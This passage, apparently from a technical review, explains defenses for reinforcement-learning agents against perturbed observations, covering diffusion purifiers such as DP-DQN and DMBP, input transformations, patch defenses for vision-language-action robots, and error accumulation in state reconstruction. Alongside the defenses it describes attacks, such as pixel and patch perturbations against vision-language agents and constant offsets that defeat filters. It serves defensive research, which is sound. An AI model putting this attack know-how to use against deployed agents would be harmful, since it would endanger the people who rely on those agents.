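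Giving both sides a memory can also hurt the agent. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, it reduced the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could choose its false reports according to the agent's first action. Sun and Zheng's experiments give the agent a memory but test it with attacks designed for agents without one, so they don't measure the harm an attacker with a memory could do. Solving the full game is not yet practical for large problems. On randomly generated games, every two additional steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a game of ten steps with four actions took 2,200 seconds.

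## Cleaning image observations with a diffusion model

A belief set is practical when the state is a pair of coordinates, but an Atari agent receives frames of 84 × 84 pixels, and Sun and Zheng consider belief tracking to require too much computation at that size. For images, they instead use knowledge of which frames the game can produce. An attacker who changes a frame pixel by pixel almost never produces another frame that could occur in the game, so a model trained on real frames can undo much of the change.

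### Why a cleaner can remove pixel noise

Sun and Zheng call a state valid if some policy can reach it from some initial state. In their Pong example, a white bar on the screen has a grey value of 236 in every frame. An attacker with a budget of 15/255 can change the bar's pixels to any value from 221 to 251, and any value other than 236 makes the frame invalid.

Nearly all the images an attacker can choose are ones the game never shows. With this budget, every pixel can take at least 16 grey levels, so there are more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible images around any given frame. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold only about 10³⁰⁸ different contents. Attacks such as PGD search only for an image that changes the agent's action, so nothing in the search favors images the game can show.

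An agent that knows a frame is invalid can recover the true frame only if it is the only valid frame within the attack budget. If there are several, the agent can still choose correctly as long as the same action is right in all of them. Pong usually meets one of these conditions. The ball is far more than 15 grey levels brighter than the background, so the attacker can't erase it or draw it somewhere else. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example from a driving simulator, where a PGD attack at 15/255 covers the camera image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were.

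The gridworld from the belief-tracking experiments does not meet the condition. Sun and Zheng observe that true and perturbed positions have very similar distributions there, so a denoising model has little to learn from.

Sun and Zheng train a generative model on clean frames and use it to move the agent's observation toward them. In principle, the agent could list every valid frame near its observation and use the list as its belief set, but checking whether an image is valid is hard, and searching for all the valid ones is harder.

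### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Sun and Zheng use the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced in 2020. Its fixed forward process turns an image into noise, and its learned reverse process turns noise into an image.

The forward process starts from a clean image x₀ and shrinks it slightly at each step while adding Gaussian noise of variance βᵢ:

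xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ × (fresh noise)

These steps combine into a single formula. If ᾱᵢ is the product of (1 − β) over the first i steps, then

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise with one value per pixel. After enough steps ᾱᵢ is close to zero and only noise remains.

To train the model, the designer picks a clean image and a random step i, draws η, and computes xᵢ from the formula. A neural network η_θ receives xᵢ and i and predicts the noise. Training minimizes the average squared error of this prediction:

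E ‖η − η_θ(xᵢ, i)‖²

The reverse process uses the prediction to go back one step. It draws xᵢ₋₁ from a Gaussian distribution with mean

[xᵢ − βᵢ η_θ(xᵢ, i) / √(1 − ᾱᵢ)] / √(1 − βᵢ)

and variance βᵢ. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and repeats this until step 0. Because each reverse step adds a little fresh noise, two runs from the same starting point give slightly different images.

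This training uses no attacked images. The network learns to remove adversarial perturbations as a side effect of learning what clean frames look like. If the bar in Pong always has the value 236, a reading of 245 must contain 9 levels of noise, whether the noise is random or adversarial.

### Earlier use with image classifiers

Nie and colleagues first applied this idea to adversarial attacks on image classifiers in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Their method, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the attacked image, runs the reverse process from there, and passes the result to the classifier. The added noise masks the attacker's perturbation, and the reverse process removes both. DiffPure outperformed earlier defenses on three image datasets. The paper names two limitations. The method is too slow for real-time tasks, and it can't defend against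 corruptions that alter colors, because diffusion models are sensitive to color.

The designer of such a cleaner has to choose how much noise to add, which involves a trade-off. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), a long diffusion guarantees that the perturbation is removed, while a short one guarantees that the cleaned image resembles the input. Some later methods guide each reverse step toward the attacked image, which keeps the result similar to it but may also restore some of the perturbation.

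*Purify++* (2023) describes the main advantage of purification as not having to retrain the classifier. However, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later and more thorough evaluation found that researchers had overestimated how much purification improves robustness.

### The DP-DQN procedure

Sun and Zheng combine a diffusion model with pessimistic Q-learning in a method called DP-DQN. Its diffusion model learns from 30 trajectories that an already trained policy records in a clean environment. It needs only a collection of clean frames, so the order of the frames doesn't matter. At each step of play the agent then does the following:

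1. It receives the perturbed observation s̃ and, in one version of the method, adds slight Gaussian noise to every pixel.
2. It treats the result as a partly noised image and runs k reverse steps from it, where k is far smaller than the number of steps needed to generate an image from pure noise.
3. It draws four cleaned images in this way and uses them as the belief set.
4. It takes the pessimistic action over the four.

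The Q-network starts as an ordinary trained DQN. It then trains for another million frames against a simulated PGD attacker, while choosing actions by the same procedure.

During this training, the replay buffer (the store of past experience from which a DQN learns) holds cleaned versions of the true states. Cleaning slightly changes every image, even unattacked ones, so a Q-network trained on original frames would have to evaluate systematically different images during play. If the cleaner blurs the edge of the paddle, for instance, the network should learn its values from frames with blurred paddles. Storing cleaned states therefore narrows the mismatch between training and testing that Sun and Zheng criticize in SA-DQN.

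The diffusion model also makes the method less dependent on true states. In one experiment on Freeway, Sun and Zheng let a PGD attacker with a budget of 1/255 perturb the agent's observations while the policy trained, and stored cleaned versions of the perturbed frames in place of the true states. The diffusion model still learned from clean data. The clean return fell from 31.2 to 29.4, and the return under PA-AD at 15/255 fell from 28.9 to 23.6. After the same kind of change in the gridworld, the belief-tracking agent lost nearly all of its return under PA-AD at the larger budget. A cleaned frame is evidently a better substitute for the true state than an average of predicted positions.

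### How many steps and how much noise

DP-DQN-O, one of the method's two versions, uses the full DDPM. It adds no noise to the observation and runs 10 reverse steps for attack budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, or 30 steps for 15/255. These step counts make sense given how much noise the model is trained to remove at each step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel used 1,000 steps, with β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under that schedule, the noise in an image has a standard deviation of about 5.5 grey levels at step 10 and about 14 at step 30. If Sun and Zheng kept this schedule (they report using default settings apart from those they list), the noise the model is trained to remove at step 30 is about the same size as the 15-grey-level attack.

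Too few steps leave part of the perturbation in place. In Freeway, under PGD at 15/255, Sun and Zheng found that the agent's returns were poor with too few steps, and that extra steps slowed it down without lowering its returns. In image classification, by contrast, too much diffusion loses the picture's content. One likely reason for the difference is that DP-DQN-O adds no noise, so it doesn't destroy detail before cleaning. Freeway frames also vary much less than photographs.

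DP-DQN-F, the faster version, uses Salimans and Ho's progressive distillation. This technique trains a new model to do in one step what the old one does in two. Repeating it cuts a 1,024-step sampler to 512 steps, then 256, and so on down to 8. One step of a 64-step sampler covers 16 of the original steps, so the agent may need only one step per frame. In training, DP-DQN-F adds noise with a standard deviation of 5/255, then takes one step of a 64-step sampler.

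The settings used in the tests vary with the attack. The table gives the settings for Pong at the smallest and largest attack budgets. The last column is the number of steps taken multiplied by the number of original steps each one covers.

| Attack and budget | Noise added | Steps taken | Sampler length | Original steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 3/255 | 1 | 128 | 8 |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 3/255 | 1 | 128 | 8 |
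| PA-AD, 1/255 | 2/255 | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 10/255 | 4 | 128 | 32 |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 1/255 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 10/255 | 3 | 32 | 96 |

In Pong, at the same attack budget of 15/255, the DP-DQN-F agent adds ten times as much noise against PGD as against MinBest, and cleans three times as deeply against PA-AD as against either. A real defender doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one setting for all of them. The Pong scores therefore overstate how well such a defender would do, by an amount that can't be estimated from the paper. Freeway is better evidence because its settings don't depend on the attack. The agent always adds noise of 3/255 and uses a 64-step sampler, taking two steps at the smallest budget and four at the others.

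Sun and Zheng describe DP-DQN as agnostic to the attack budget. This is true of the policy, since a single policy trained at 1/255 produced all the results, but less true of the cleaner, because they change its settings with the budget. If the Freeway result about extra steps holds in other games, a defender using the full version could always run 30 steps.

Another idea is to estimate the right amount of noise from each observation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested this on a different kind of agent, which uses a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input) to choose a product on a rendered shopping page. The attacker knew the model but not the defense, and could change each pixel in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. On 60 attacked pages, the agent's accuracy was 56.7% with SSNI, a purifier that estimates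 a noise level for each input, and 75% with a fixed noise level that had the same accuracy on clean pages.

The estimate failed because smooth perturbations looked like ordinary image content. SSNI's estimated level was only about 1% higher for the attacked photos than for clean ones. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise until the model's internal representation of the image stabilizes. It did even worse, at 30%. For a defender who doesn't know the attack, the results favor a fixed noise level, set as high as possible without losing too much performance on clean images.

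### How many cleaned samples

Sun and Zheng use four samples and report no experiments with other numbers. The effect of drawing more depends on how the agent combines them. Under the pessimistic rule, an additional sample can lower an action's worst value but never raise it, so a single badly cleaned image is more likely to determine the choice. If the agent takes a vote, additional samples make the outcome more stable.

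Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this choice when the model answers questions about text in photographs. With one of their diffusion purifiers, averaging the scores of four draws lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.8 percentage points, while a vote over 20 draws with the same purifier lowered it by 4.0.

Progressive distillation normally produces a deterministic sampler, so the four samples in the distilled version of DP-DQN can differ only if each starts from its own draw of added noise. The published pseudocode draws the noise once per step, before generating the set. Anyone reimplementing the method should check that the four images differ, because the pessimistic rule has no effect if they are identical.

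### Which part does the work

An ablation in Pong, under PA-AD at 15/255, tested the cleaner and the pessimistic rule separately. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier gridworld ablation, where the state estimate came from tracking.

| Variant | Pong, PA-AD at 15/255 | Gridworld, PGD at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −21 | −53 |
| Pessimism only | −21 | −71 |
| State estimate only | 18.8 | 45.7 |
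| Both | 19.3 | 176 |

In Pong, the cleaner alone provides 39.8 of the 40.3 points that the complete method gains over a plain DQN. The remaining half point is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, and each average covers only ten episodes. In the gridworld, the state estimate alone provides less than half of the gain. The results probably differ between the two environments because of the belief sets. Several positions in the gridworld can fit the same history and require different actions, so it matters how the agent chooses among them. Four cleaned versions of one Pong frame show the ball and paddles in nearly the same places, and the best action is usually the same in all four.

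The cleaner-only agent was an ordinary DQN that acted on a single cleaned image and had never been trained on cleaned frames. Sun and Zheng thus show that, at least in Pong, one can add a diffusion model to an existing agent without retraining it and recover almost all of its return, much as *Purify++* describes for classifiers. Training on a replay buffer of cleaned states must therefore add little in Pong, although it could help more in a game where cleaning distorts the frames more.

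The −21 for pessimism alone is harder to interpret. That agent took the worst case over random images from the ε-ball around the observation, almost all of which are invalid, noisy frames. Its Q-network was trained on cleaned frames, so its values for these images meant little. A pessimistic agent might do much better with a list of the valid frames nearby, but it would need the cleaner to produce that list.

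### Cheaper input transformations

Some simpler transformations remove small perturbations without a generative model. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested several of them on five simulated control tasks, in which the agent observes between 4 and 111 numbers instead of an image. They start from a bound on the loss that an optimal attacker can cause. For a policy whose output changes gradually with its input, the loss is at most a constant times

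max over s and s̃ of ‖T_train(s) − T_test(s̃)‖,

where T_train and T_test are the transformations applied in training and in testing. The bound suggests two designs. The designer can apply the same coarse transformation in both phases, so that s and s̃ land on the same value or close to it. Or the designer can train on unaltered states and, in testing, apply a denoiser that maps s̃ back to s.

Bit-depth reduction and vector quantization follow the first design. Bit-depth reduction rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. If the 256 grey levels are split into eight bands of 32, the bar in Pong, at level 236, falls in the band from 224 to 255. An attack of 3 levels leaves it in that band, so rounding removes the attack. An attack of 15 levels can lower it to 221, which is in the band below, and rounding then enlarges the change.

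Vector quantization groups the states seen in training into clusters and replaces each observation as a whole with the center of the nearest cluster. Luu and colleagues used between 100,000 and 500,000 clusters and updated them as the agent trained.

For the second design, the researchers trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They took states from the agent's replay buffer as training data and perturbed them with an attack that lowers the Q-value. They also tried a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a probability distribution instead of a single point.

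The table gives average returns for two of the walking tasks. "Aware" means that the PA-AD attack took the transformation into account, and "unaware" means that it did not.

| Method | Ant, no attack | Ant, unaware | Ant, aware | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, unaware | Walker2d, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 6859 | −962 | −962 | 6242 | 1782 | 1782 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 6543 | 899 | 719 | 6266 | 5968 | 4019 |
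| Vector quantization | 4785 | 4569 | 4103 | 5455 | 5211 | 5193 |
| Autoencoder | 6002 | 1384 | −154 | 6211 | 3280 | 3011 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5957 | 1646 | −150 | 6184 | 3240 | 3143 |

Vector quantization loses the least return under attack, but it reduces clean return by 30% on Ant and 13% on Walker2d because it makes many different states look identical to the agent. Its average return across Ant, Walker2d and Hopper was 4,216, compared with 4,196 for an agent trained with the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

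Bit-depth reduction barely lowers the return when there is no attack. Its protection depends on the grid spacing relative to the attack budget. On Walker2d, the spacing was 0.1 and the budget 0.05, so the attacker could just reach a neighboring grid point from any value, and the defense still worked well. On Ant, the spacing was 0.05 and the budget 0.15, so the attacker could move each number several grid points away, and the agent lost most of its return.

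The autoencoders did worst against an informed attacker. On Ant their returns fell below zero, and on a pole-balancing task both had lower average returns than the undefended agent. Luu and colleagues attribute this to the denoiser being a neural network, which gives the attacker a second network to exploit. A diffusion model is also a neural network, though the randomness of its reverse steps makes it harder to attack. The DP-DQN experiments used attacks designed for agents without a cleaner, so they don't show how much protection would remain against an informed attacker.

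Rounding and autoencoders add less than 2% to the running time on Ant. Vector quantization adds about 20% and raises the training time from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps. Luu and colleagues judge that it takes too much computation for Atari frames. It might also work poorly on them, because two frames that differ only in the position of a small ball are almost the same distance from every cluster center and could easily be assigned to the same one.

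For image inputs, Lin and colleagues compared a four-step diffusion purifier with rounding, JPEG compression and other transformations that need little compute. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean shopping pages by 3 points, and they set the strength of each other transformation so that it lowered accuracy by no more than that. Against perturbations that the attacker had optimized to survive compression and rescaling, accuracy was 85% with the purifier and 40% with either rounding to 3 bits or JPEG compression.

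### Purifiers for robot policies

Choosing a product takes a single decision, but a robot makes a series of them, and a mistake in one changes everything it sees afterward. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a purifier that protects OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. The attacks are adversarial patches, which cover a limited area of the image but may completely change the pixels there. A purifier that assumes small changes to every pixel is not designed for such attacks.

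RECLAIM makes local edits to the image instead of using a diffusion model. It looks for regions that persistently receive much of the policy's attention (the weight the model gives to each part of the image), and discounts those that contain the robot's arm and gripper. It then tries several edits on each suspicious region and runs the policy on every edited image. An edit qualifies if it draws attention away from the region, and if a different kind of edit leaves attention elsewhere in the image much the same. RECLAIM ranks the qualifying edits by how much they reduce attention to the region, with a bonus for making the predicted action less uncertain. It stores successful edits and checks them again as the scene changes.

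Under one patch attack, the undefended policy completed none of its simulated manipulation tasks. With RECLAIM, it succeeded in 52.9% of attempts, compared with 40.8% for a sped-up version of PAD, an older patch-removal method. Success rates ranged from 38% to 55% across four attacks. Each decision took 549 milliseconds on average, which allows fewer than two movements per second. The method also needs accurate readings of the robot's joint positions, so an attacker who can also falsify those readings could mislead it about where the arm is.

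*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defends these robots by fine-tuning the part of the model that processes images, rather than by cleaning the images themselves. This requires attacked examples and changes to the model before deployment, but adds no computation to each movement.

### Signs that a cleaner is failing

The simplest test is to run the agent with the cleaner and no attacker. In Pong, DP-DQN-O scored 19.9 and DP-DQN-F scored 20.8, compared with 21 for a plain DQN. In Freeway, they scored 28.8 and 31.2, compared with 34 for the plain DQN. DP-DQN-O's 15% loss in Freeway is large enough to investigate. Part of it may come from pessimism or the additional training, and running the original DQN on cleaned frames would show how much comes from the cleaner.

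Similarity between images is a less reliable measure. Sun and Zheng report that the perturbed and true frames are closer to each other after the model cleans both. A cleaner that turned every input into the same picture would score perfectly on that measure. The distance from the cleaned perturbed frame to the uncleaned true frame is more informative, but it can also be small when the cleaned frame contains a serious error. If the ball covers four of the 7,056 pixels in a Pong frame, removing it changes less than 0.1% of the image. The training loss has the same weakness because it gives every pixel equal weight.

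Nobody appears to have reported a diffusion model erasing the ball, and it can't have happened often in Sun and Zheng's experiments, where returns were near 20. But Lin and colleagues found that the damage from cleaning is concentrated in small, decisive parts of an image. Cleaning only the product photos on a shopping page reduced the agent's accuracy as much as cleaning the whole page, while cleaning everything except the photos reduced it by less than one point.

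Resizing the images did more damage than the diffusion. Many purifiers shrink their input to 256 × 256 pixels. One that did so lowered scores by 35.7 points on questions about text in photographs, but by 4.0 points when it processed the images in tiles at full size. Part of that difference comes from the tiled version's larger number of draws. Atari frames are small enough for a diffusion model to process whole, so an Atari agent avoids this problem.

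In a simulator, the designer can test for lost objects by comparing the ball's position in the true and cleaned frames. The designer can also count how often the agent chooses the same action for both frames, and look separately at the moments when the choice matters most, such as just before the ball reaches the paddle.

Scenes that are missing from the training data cause a different error. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues, for image classifiers, that a diffusion model pushes an unfamiliar image toward the nearest images it trained on. The classifier might then fail on an image it could have recognized unaltered. DP-DQN is exposed to this problem because its 30 training trajectories come from a policy that plays well. They contain few frames in which the agent is badly out of position, which is where a successful attack puts it. The diffusion model could then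 replace the real scene with a more familiar one when the agent needs to recover.

Recording some trajectories with random or deliberately poor actions would fill part of this gap. A defender who knows the attack budget ε can also compare each cleaned image with the observation. The true frame lies within ε of the observation, so if cleaning changes some pixels by much more than ε, it has removed or added something beyond what the attacker could have altered.

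## Reconstructing the state from past observations and actions

DP-DQN can clean an attacked Atari frame because the attack produces a picture that the game never shows. But when the observations are a simulated walking robot's joint angles and speeds, adding 0.05 to one angle usually gives another posture that the robot could be in, so the altered reading alone shows no sign of tampering. It may still conflict with the robot's previous posture and last action, which together determine roughly where the joints can be now.

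An agent can sometimes use its history to detect even a constant offset. In the belief-set example, the number line was open, and when the attacker always added 2, the agent could never narrow its position to fewer than five candidates. But suppose the agent knows that a wall stops it at position 10. If it keeps moving right and its readings stop rising at 12, it must be at 10, and the offset must be 2.

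Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, reconstruct the state when sensor calibration shifts between episodes. Their agent observes the true state plus an unknown offset that stays fixed for the episode. Subtracting one observation from the next cancels the offset, which reveals the agent's movement but not its position. A diffusion model generates positions consistent with a window of these movements and the actions that produced them. In one maze, an agent that moves north three times and then hits a wall could be in any of four regions.

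The offsets in these experiments come from real-world time series. An attacker who varied the offset within an episode would falsify the movements too. The method also has no movements at the start of an episode, so it begins with a forecast based on offsets from earlier episodes.

### How DMBP works

DMBP, a diffusion model-based predictor, is the most direct use of history as a defense. Yang and Xu (2024) designed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories without interacting with the environment. Defenses such as ATLA don't directly apply there because they train the agent against a live attacker.

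DMBP is a denoiser that stands between the sensors and the policy. At each step it does the following:

1. It scales the perturbed observation s̃ₜ by √ᾱₖ and treats the result as the true state after k steps of the forward diffusion process.
2. It runs k reverse steps from there. In each one, a network predicts the remaining noise from the partly denoised state, the agent's last action and DMBP's own estimates of the previous states.
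3. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results to get the estimate ŝₜ.
4. The policy acts on ŝₜ, and DMBP stores the estimate and the action for use in the next step.

The network takes the last four estimates as input in all the published settings. One part summarizes them, and a second part combines the summary with the current reading, the last action and the latest estimate. Yang and Xu repeat the latest estimate because it is the most informative about the current state. A plain network that received all the inputs at once predicted the noise poorly.

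The diffusion process has only 10 steps. Under the published schedule, the noise at the tenth step has a standard deviation of about 0.16, slightly above the largest noise in the main tests. DMBP therefore corrects the observation, on the assumption that it is roughly right, rather than generating a state from scratch.

Averaging the 50 samples prevents a single unusual sample from reaching the policy, but it can fail when the plausible states are far apart. If the history fits two separate places in a maze, their average may lie inside a wall. Ada and colleagues therefore keep a set of candidates, much as DP-DQN keeps four cleaned images.

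DMBP trains its denoiser separately from the policy, so one denoiser can work with any policy for the same task. The released code trains the policy first and uses it only to monitor the denoiser's progress. However, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who include both of DMBP's inventors, note in *ADG* that DMBP cannot handle perturbations in the recorded trajectories it trains on.

### Training on its own outputs

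A diffusion model of this kind would normally train with the true previous states as its history, but during play it has only its own estimates. Yang and Xu identify this mismatch as the source of severe error accumulation. A small error in one estimate becomes part of the input for the next, and the network has not learned to handle errors in its history.

Their training procedure therefore includes such histories. It takes a stretch of recorded trajectory and starts with N true states as the history. It adds noise to the next true state, has the network predict the noise, and subtracts the prediction to get an estimate. The estimate then enters the history in place of the true state, and the procedure moves on to the following state, until it has covered M states. The loss adds up the errors in all M noise predictions:

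L = ‖η_θ(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, H) − ηₜ‖² + Σₘ ‖η_θ(xₘ, aₘ₋₁, Ĥₘ) − ηₘ‖², for m from t + 1 to t + M − 1

Here xₘ is the true state sₘ after i steps of forward diffusion, ηₘ is the noise it contains, H is the true history and Ĥₘ is the history with estimates in place of the states from t onward. Each estimate comes from solving the forward formula for the state:

ŝₘ = [xₘ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) η_θ] / √ᾱᵢ

This takes less computation than running the full reverse chain at every step. Yang and Xu call the loss non-Markovian because it depends on more than the current step. If M = 1, the sum disappears and the ordinary diffusion loss remains.

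They tested several values of M on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, with data from an expert policy. With M = 1, the estimates drifted away from the true trajectory, and the drift worsened as training went on. With M = 6, some estimates were wrong, but the errors did not carry over to later ones. Larger values brought almost no further gain. For the other two walking tasks, they used M = 2 and M = 4.

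### Results under noise and attack

The main experiments use three simulated robots and five offline learning algorithms. The table shows results for one of the algorithms, Diffusion QL. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Medium-replay" data were collected while training a policy up to a medium level of performance. Noise size is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise and the largest change to any coordinate for the two attacks. Each pair gives the score without DMBP, then with it.

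| Task, data and noise size | No noise, no DMBP | Gaussian noise | Action attack | Q-value attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert, 0.05 | 92.9 | 4.8 / 75.2 | 4.3 / 62.9 | 8.0 / 71.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay, 0.10 | 47.7 | 30.1 / 45.6 | 22.3 / 34.5 | 37.0 / 38.6 |
| Hopper, expert, 0.05 | 104.9 | 38.2 / 84.8 | 36.8 / 37.1 | 66.7 / 59.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, 0.10 | 95.7 | 25.9 / 85.9 | 9.9 / 38.3 | 51.2 / 62.5 |
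| Walker2d, expert, 0.10 | 109.6 | 93.3 / 109.1 | 36.6 / 88.2 | 101.1 / 102.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay, 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 / 91.3 | 7.2 / 66.1 | 47.2 / 68.0 |

DMBP restores most of the score under random noise, but on HalfCheetah with expert data, the score with DMBP falls from 75.2 to 39.8 when the noise doubles to 0.10. Its results under attack are more mixed. On Hopper with expert data, it makes no difference against the action attack and lowers the score against the Q-value attack.

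One of the five algorithms, RORL, already trains for smoothness. Adding DMBP to it raised the score on Hopper with medium-replay data from 51.1 to 104.2 under Gaussian noise of 0.15. On Walker2d with medium-replay data at the same noise, the score stayed at about 89. On Hopper with expert data, DMBP lowered RORL's score under the Q-value attack from 79.8 to 59.4. The results table has no scores for DMBP at zero noise, so a designer can't tell from it whether DMBP lowers the score when observations are unperturbed.

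Both attacks are weak. The attacker draws 20 random perturbations within the budget and picks either the one that changes the action most or the one that leads to the lowest Q-value. In a space of 11 or 17 dimensions, 20 random draws are much less effective than following the gradient. Yang and Xu let the attacker denoise all 20 candidates before choosing, so the attack takes the denoiser's output into account. But the attacker considers only the current step and doesn't try to corrupt the history that later estimates depend on.

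The budgets are also hard to compare with those in other work because Yang and Xu apply them to unnormalized coordinates. A change of 0.05 matters much more to a joint angle than to a speed of several units per second.

### Filling in missing coordinates

DMBP can also fill in missing readings, such as when a sensor fails, using a technique from image editing called inpainting. It starts with random noise in every coordinate and runs 100 reverse steps. At each step, it sets the known coordinates to their observed values plus the right amount of noise for that step, while the network's reverse process supplies the unknown ones. The known and unknown values may be inconsistent at first, so DMBP adds a little noise to the combined state and repeats the step several times before moving on.

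Yang and Xu hid one to five observation coordinates from the second step of each episode onward. Hopper has 11 coordinates, and the other two robots have 17 each. They tested hiding each coordinate alone, then 30 random groups of each larger size. With medium-replay data, policies using DMBP scored only slightly lower than they did with complete observations.

DMBP's reconstruction of missing coordinates suggests that, if the defender can tell which sensor an attacker controls, the agent could discard that sensor's readings and reconstruct them from the rest. In the experiments, though, DMBP was given the positions of the missing coordinates, the other coordinates were accurate, and the first state was complete. The derivation of the training loss also assumes that the agent has the exact first state. An attacker who is present from the start of the episode violates this assumption.

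### How errors accumulate

A simple model shows how fast errors build up when each estimate depends on the previous one. Suppose a reconstruction carries forward a fraction ρ of the previous error and adds a new error e:

Eₜ = ρEₜ₋₁ + e

The error stops growing when Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁, which gives E = e/(1 − ρ). Starting from an accurate state, it develops as follows.

| Step | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
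| 1 | e | e |
| 2 | 1.5e | 1.9e |
| 5 | 1.94e | 4.10e |
| 10 | 2.00e | 6.51e |
| 20 | 2.00e | 8.78e |
| Limit | 2e | 10e |

If each step adds an error e of 0.01 and carries over a fraction ρ of the previous error, the total error settles at 0.02 when ρ = 0.5 and at 0.1 when ρ = 0.9. An error of 0.1 is as large as the noise in many of the DMBP tests. A single bad estimate also matters for longer when ρ is larger. Its effect halves at every step when ρ = 0.5, but takes about seven steps to halve when ρ = 0.9. If ρ is 1 or more, the total error keeps growing.

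Even when an estimator reads only a short window of its past estimates, an error can affect its output for much longer than that window. DMBP, for example, reads four past estimates, but each of these depended on the four before it. Errors fade sooner if the estimator relies more on the new observation. Training on imperfect histories also helps because it teaches the network to rely less on its own past outputs. The environment can also reduce errors, as when a robot's foot reaches the ground and many different earlier errors lead to nearly the same estimate.

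Another way to avoid the build-up of errors is to predict several steps at once. In *Diffusion World Model*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generate a whole sequence of future states and rewards in a single pass, so no prediction serves as input to the next. They use these sequences for planning and value estimation. A defense that has to produce a new estimate at every step can use the same method to fill a gap in the readings, but the method still needs a reliable estimate of the state to start from.

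### How far to trust the new reading

The most consequential choice is how to weigh the new reading against the prediction. Let g be the weight on the reading and 1 − g the weight on the prediction. Suppose that the dynamics carry an old error forward unchanged, and that the prediction adds an error m of its own at each step. If the attacker shifts the reading by d, the error in the estimate is

Eₜ = (1 − g)(Eₜ₋₁ + m) + gd

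so ρ is 1 − g. The table shows the size at which each kind of error settles when it acts alone.

| Weight on the reading | ρ | Prediction error m | Random noise with standard deviation σ | Constant offset d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | m | 0.58σ | d |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9m | 0.23σ | d |

Giving the reading less weight removes more random noise, because successive perturbations partly cancel. It gives no lasting protection against a constant offset, which eventually enters the estimate in full. With a weight of 0.1, half of the offset has entered after seven steps. An attacker can therefore defeat this filter by applying the same offset at every step, and good results under random noise are little evidence of how the filter would perform against such an attack. A landmark such as the wall at position 10 is an exception, because the dynamics there no longer carry the old error forward.

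DMBP's network learns how much to rely on each input instead of using a single setting for g. It learns this from training noise that is always random and independent from one step to the next, so it may rely too much on the readings when an attacker coordinates the perturbations.

### CaDiff and incomplete observations

DMBP assumes that a clean observation would contain the complete state. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It studies the perturbed partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent observes only part of the state and both its observations and its rewards are noisy. The proposed method, CaDiff, tries to recover a "causal state", a summary that contains only what the agent needs to predict rewards and future states.

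The first of CaDiff's two main parts is a diffusion model whose forward and reverse processes differ in length, which Li and colleagues call asynchronous. They assume that the noise in an observation is equivalent to δ steps of forward diffusion. The forward process therefore starts at step δ and adds noise up to step K, while the reverse process runs from step K back to step 0. The reverse process removes δ more steps of noise than the forward process added, and this extra noise is the estimated perturbation. The model denoises observations and rewards separately, using the previous causal state and the last action as context.

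Unlike DMBP, CaDiff learns from noisy experience while the agent trains, so it needs no clean recordings and relies instead on the assumption about δ. The published formula for the denoised input subtracts noise defined as a sample from a normal distribution. Subtracting a new random sample would add noise to the input, so anyone reimplementing the method should presumably subtract the network's prediction instead.

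The second part is a bisimulation metric, which measures how much two states differ in their consequences. For a causal state ŝ and an observation o it is

d(ŝ, o) = maxₐ [C_r W(rewards after ŝ and o) + C_s W(next states after ŝ and o)],

where both comparisons assume the same action a. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. The constants C_r and C_s set the weight of rewards and transitions. The distance is zero only if the two lead to the same rewards and next states whatever the agent does. A recurrent network, which maps observations to causal states, trains to keep this distance small. It can then ignore details with no consequences, but it has to keep apart states that look alike and lead to different rewards or transitions. A denoiser that minimizes average error has no such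 incentive, as the example of the erased Pong ball showed.

Li and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two states is at most d/C_r. From this they bound the loss in value from using the estimated state:

|V(true causal state) − V(estimate)| ≤ [2ε̂ + E_ζ + (2C_r E_φ + 2C_s E_θ)/(1 − C_s − C_r)] / [C_r(1 − γ)]

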